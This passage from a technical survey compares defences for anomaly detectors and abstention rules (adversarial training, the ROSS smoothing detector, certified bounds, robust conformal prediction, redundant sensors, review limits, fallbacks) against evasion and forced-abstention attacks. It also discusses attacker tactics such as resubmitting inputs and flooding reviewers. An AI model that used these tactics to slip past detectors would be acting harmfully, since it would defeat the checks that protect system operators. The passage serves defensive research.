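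Sournac and colleagues prove that if each logarithm moves by at most ρ, no probability changes by more than a factor of e^(2ρ). For ρ = 0.1 that factor is 1.22, so a probability of 0.9 could fall no lower than about 0.74. Training encourages a small ρ but doesn't guarantee one on new images.

The method takes no more computing time than comparable adversarial training, according to the paper. With basic image processing, EV-AT was slightly less accurate than IKL-AT under attack (55.4 vs 56.2 per cent) but more accurate on ordinary images (88.2 vs 85.0 per cent), which gave it the better average. Its AUGRC under attack was also better (10.7 vs 11.3 per cent).

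However, AutoAttack searches for wrong labels and has no term for the entropy that EV-AT uses to decide when to abstain. The main tests of EV-AT don't include an attack like PGD+, which changes the label and then lowers the uncertainty, or one that tries to raise the entropy of a correct answer. The abstention rule also does not use the total amount of evidence. Amounts of 18, 1 and 1 give the same entropy as 180, 10 and 10, so the rule, like the softmax, measures confidence rather than fit.

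The Fisher-information penalty for learned samplers applies a similar idea to a posterior, and it too can make a system less certain than it should be. Defences that only correct for low confidence can make a system too certain. Compression scaling, which Ledda and colleagues attribute to Obadinma and colleagues, moves low confidence scores into a higher range. This should reduce forced abstentions, but it could make evasion easier if it also raises the confidence of anomalies.

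### Adding noise to blunt the attack

Smoothing can be applied to a network that is already trained, whereas adversarial training requires control over how the network learns. ROSS, the detector that Stoica and colleagues propose, makes 25 copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, and computes a detection score for every copy. It then takes the median score, so a carefully designed change to the input has to work on most of the noisy copies to have an effect.

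ROSS also rewards stability, because the scores of ordinary images tend to vary less under noise. In this paper, a higher score means a more ordinary input. If the median m is above a limit s, which 95 per cent of ordinary images exceed, the final score is

s + (m − s) × (1 + 0.05/d),

where d is the median distance of the 25 scores from m. Suppose s is 2 and m is 3. With d = 0.05 the final score is 4, but with d = 0.5 it is only 3.1. Inputs below the limit get no bonus, because some anomalies have scores that are low but very stable.

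Stoica and colleagues tested attacks in both directions. The table shows AUROC on CIFAR-10 at different noise levels, with a form of entropy as the base score. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Noise (standard deviation) | No attack | Forced abstention, 2/255 | Evasion, 2/255 | Forced abstention, 8/255 | Evasion, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.793 | 0.777 | 0.448 | 0.189 |
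| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.807 | 0.793 | 0.549 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.569 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.589 | 0.577 | 0.558 | 0.505 |

Without smoothing, the same score fell to 0.260 under forced abstention and 0.035 under evasion at 8/255. Noise of 0.1, the paper's usual setting, is a great improvement, but it only brings the detector back to slightly better than chance. At the highest noise level, attacks make little difference because the detector is nearly useless even without them. On CIFAR-100, every version of ROSS did worse than chance against both kinds of attack at 8/255. The paper's ImageNet tests don't include attacks.

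ROSS performs more evenly against the two attacks than earlier detectors that alter their inputs. PRO resisted forced abstention better than evasion, though one might expect it to be good at exposing disguised anomalies. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PRO with the best base score had an AUROC of 0.541 under forced abstention and 0.196 under evasion. With the same base score, ROSS scored 0.591 and 0.588.

These attacks targeted the base score, not the smoothed one. Stoica and colleagues argue that this gives the attacker the clearest gradient, since the noise is fairly small. They also attacked ROSS itself by averaging gradients over random noise, and found this attack weaker by about 3 points of AUROC. But that test used only five noisy copies and a budget of 4/255, and a weak result can reflect a badly tuned attack, so it is limited evidence about an attacker who has studied the defence.

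Random noise can also let an attacker succeed by resubmitting the same input. If ROSS draws new noise for each submission, an anomaly near the threshold will sometimes pass by chance. An input that passes one time in ten has a 65 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. An operator could prevent this by using a secret key to derive the noise from the input, so that the same image always gets the same score, but an attacker could still try slightly different images.

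On one graphics card, ROSS took only 11.4 milliseconds per image, up from 9.6, because the card had enough spare capacity to process the 25 copies together. The system still does 25 times as much arithmetic, which matters most when a flood of requests is already keeping the hardware busy. Using five copies instead of 25 lowered AUROC by less than half a point.

### Proofs for small changes

A certified bound covers every change within the budget, including attacks that no test has tried. In 2020, Meinke and Hein published a detector that fits one density model to ordinary data and another to outliers. The two models determine how much weight the classifier's answer gets, and the answer approaches equal odds for all classes as inputs move far from the ordinary data. A year later, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein used a small network trained to tell ordinary inputs from outliers. The network was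 simple enough that they could calculate an upper limit on its output for all changes within a budget.

With K classes, the reported confidence in this second design is

s × (classifier's confidence) + (1 − s)/K,

where s is the small network's probability that the input is ordinary. Suppose there are ten classes and the calculation shows that no allowed change can raise s for some anomaly above 0.2. Even if the classifier is completely certain, the reported confidence is then at most 0.28, and a system that requires 0.9 will abstain. If the limit on s is 0.95, the confidence could reach 0.955 and the proof gives no protection.

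A bound of this kind stops evasion for the anomalies it covers, but it does not prevent forced abstention, because an attacker can still lower the model's confidence on an ordinary image. It is also most useful for inputs far from the ordinary data. Li and colleagues report that confidence-based detectors, including the one from 2020, accepted on average more than 60 per cent of foreign images in tests with CIFAR-10 and more than 80 per cent with CIFAR-100.

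Robust conformal prediction instead guarantees that the prediction set keeps its coverage even after an attack within the budget. In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) build networks whose outputs never change by more than the input does, so the maximum change in each label's score is known. If the budget is 0.02 and the score changes at most 2.5 times as fast as the input, no attack can shift the score by more than 0.05. The system then includes every label whose score passes the usual threshold or misses it by no more than 0.05.

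The test on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, used a target of 90 per cent coverage and a Euclidean budget of 0.02. The prediction sets contained 111 labels on average and included the correct one 97.4 per cent of the time. A competing method based on random noise returned all 1,000 labels for every image and took 7.9 seconds per image, compared with 0.012 seconds for the first method.

The budget is extremely small. An ordinary ImageNet input has about 150,000 numbers, and changing each by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 12, or 600 times the budget. A system that acts only when one label remains would abstain on almost any set of 111 labels, so the guarantee itself leads to the abstentions that a forced-abstention attacker wants. The guarantee also applies only to images that have a correct label, so the method does not promise to refuse a photograph of something outside the 1,000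 classes.

Massena and colleagues offer an alternative that keeps the usual small prediction sets. An operator uses extra held-out data to calculate the most that coverage could fall under attack, for every attack budget at once. This doesn't make the system more robust. Earlier calculations of this kind contained an error because they reused the calibration data.

The same approach could in principle protect a misfit trigger in both directions. If no allowed change can move the misfit score by more than 0.5, an attacker can't get an anomaly accepted if its score is at least 0.5 above the threshold, or an ordinary input refused if its score is at least 0.5 below. Massena and colleagues did not test this. The approach would need a model of the inputs whose misfit score changes slowly as the input changes, but the scores of the flow models that Pope and colleagues attacked changed very fast.

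### Measurements that an attacker can't rewrite

Researchers have tested defences outside the misfit score much less than they have tested detectors. The main exception is protecting sensors in power grids, where the benefit follows from the algebra of the linear model. The case for most of the others rests on reasoning about what an attacker would have to do.

One option is to sign each measurement cryptographically, so that the system can detect changes made in transit. This stops evasion by an attacker on the network, but not by someone who heats the thermometer with a lighter, because the thermometer will sign the false reading. An attacker can also still force the system to abstain by corrupting enough readings, since it has to discard any reading whose signature fails and will have nothing left to check.

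Spare sensors help with both problems. Suppose five sensors measure the same temperature and an attacker controls two. If the honest ones read 13.8, 14.0 and 14.1 and the attacker sets the others to 20, the median is 14.1. Whatever the attacker chooses, the median stays between the lowest and highest honest readings. If the attacker removes two readings instead, three remain. This defence requires four extra sensors, and it fails once the attacker controls three of the five, which may take no more effort than controlling one if they all share a manufacturer, a cable or a password.

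### Checks with different blind spots

In the temperature example, checking both the residuals and the average caught changes that one check alone would miss. But the system has to abstain when either check fires, so adding checks produces more false alarms. With three independent checks, each with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the system would refuse about 297 of the 10,000 daily requests, again more than the reviewers can handle. To keep the total rate at 1 per cent, the operator has to relax each check until its own rate is about a third of a per cent, which makes each one easier to evade.

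Requiring two of the three checks to agree cuts false alarms to about three a day. It also makes forcing an abstention harder than under the "either" rule, because an attacker has to trip two checks. But it makes evasion easier, because an anomaly that only one check can detect will now pass, which defeats the purpose of combining checks with different blind spots.

The checks also have to differ in substance. TriScore's three signals all came from the same network, and an attacker who knew about them defeated the detector. A second sensor of another type, or a test based on the physics of the process, is more likely to fail independently than a second score from the same features. None of the detectors above has been tested against an attacker who had to defeat such unrelated checks at once.

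### Limits for each source

The flood of 150 requests works because the reviewers treat all alarms alike. Suppose the 10,000 daily requests come from 1,000 users who send ten each, and the operator allows each user two reviews a day. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, only about one honest user in 9,000 will need a third review on a given day. An attacker with a single account can add only two cases a day to the queue, and needs 75 accounts to add 150.

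A limit on refusals would also slow an attacker searching for the threshold. Methods that learn from the system's replies often need thousands of queries, many of which end in a refusal. Locking an account after ten refusals would end most such searches early.

A per-account limit on reviews doesn't stop an attacker with many accounts, so its value depends on how much a new account costs. It can also harm legitimate users. If an attacker alters their inputs, by putting stickers on traffic signs or planting a document in a shared collection, the alarms come from the victims' accounts and use up their reviews. Once an account reaches the limit, the system has to keep refusing anomalous inputs or use a fallback that needs no reviewer. Otherwise, an attacker could use up the reviews and then submit an anomalous input that the system would no longer refuse.

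None of these measures restrains the system's owner, who can build refusals into the model. Restraining the owner requires an outside audit, such as the one in *Confidential Guardian*.

### Fallbacks that keep a reduced service

An abstention does less damage if the user still gets something. A boiler controller could return to a fixed, conservative setting instead of shutting down. A lender could offer a small standard loan while a full application waits. A system that answers questions from documents could show the documents it found.

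In the loss formula, a better fallback lowers c_R, the loss from refusing an ordinary input. If c_R falls from 1 unit to 0.2 in the example at the start of this section, the best false-alarm rate rises from about 1 per cent to 2.3 per cent. The daily loss without an attack falls from 194 to 91. Under evasion it falls from 962 to 663, because the stricter threshold lets through 31 per cent of disguised anomalies instead of 43 per cent. Each forced abstention also causes a fifth of the previous loss. A better fallback therefore reduces the damage from both attacks, while most of the other defences reduce the damage from one and increase it from the other.

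This works only if the fallback runs without people. The stricter threshold refuses about 228 requests a day, already more than the reviewers can handle, and an attacker can add as many more as the system will accept. As Lorenz and colleagues concluded from their attack, the fallback needs enough capacity for the system's full load. Reviewers could then check a random sample of the refused requests. If an attacker sent 150 of 378 refused requests, a sample of 200 would still include about 120 ordinary ones, and users whose requests weren't in the sample would keep the reduced service.

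The remaining danger is an attacker who wants the fallback itself. Slowing down is a safe default for a car on an empty street but may cause a collision on a motorway. An applicant who would fail the full assessment could submit an odd-looking application to get the small standard loan. The operator therefore has to consider what would happen if someone could trigger each fallback at will, and limit what an attacker could gain from it. A lender could cap the standard loan at an amount it can afford to lose, although a lower cap also makes the fallback less useful to honest applicants.
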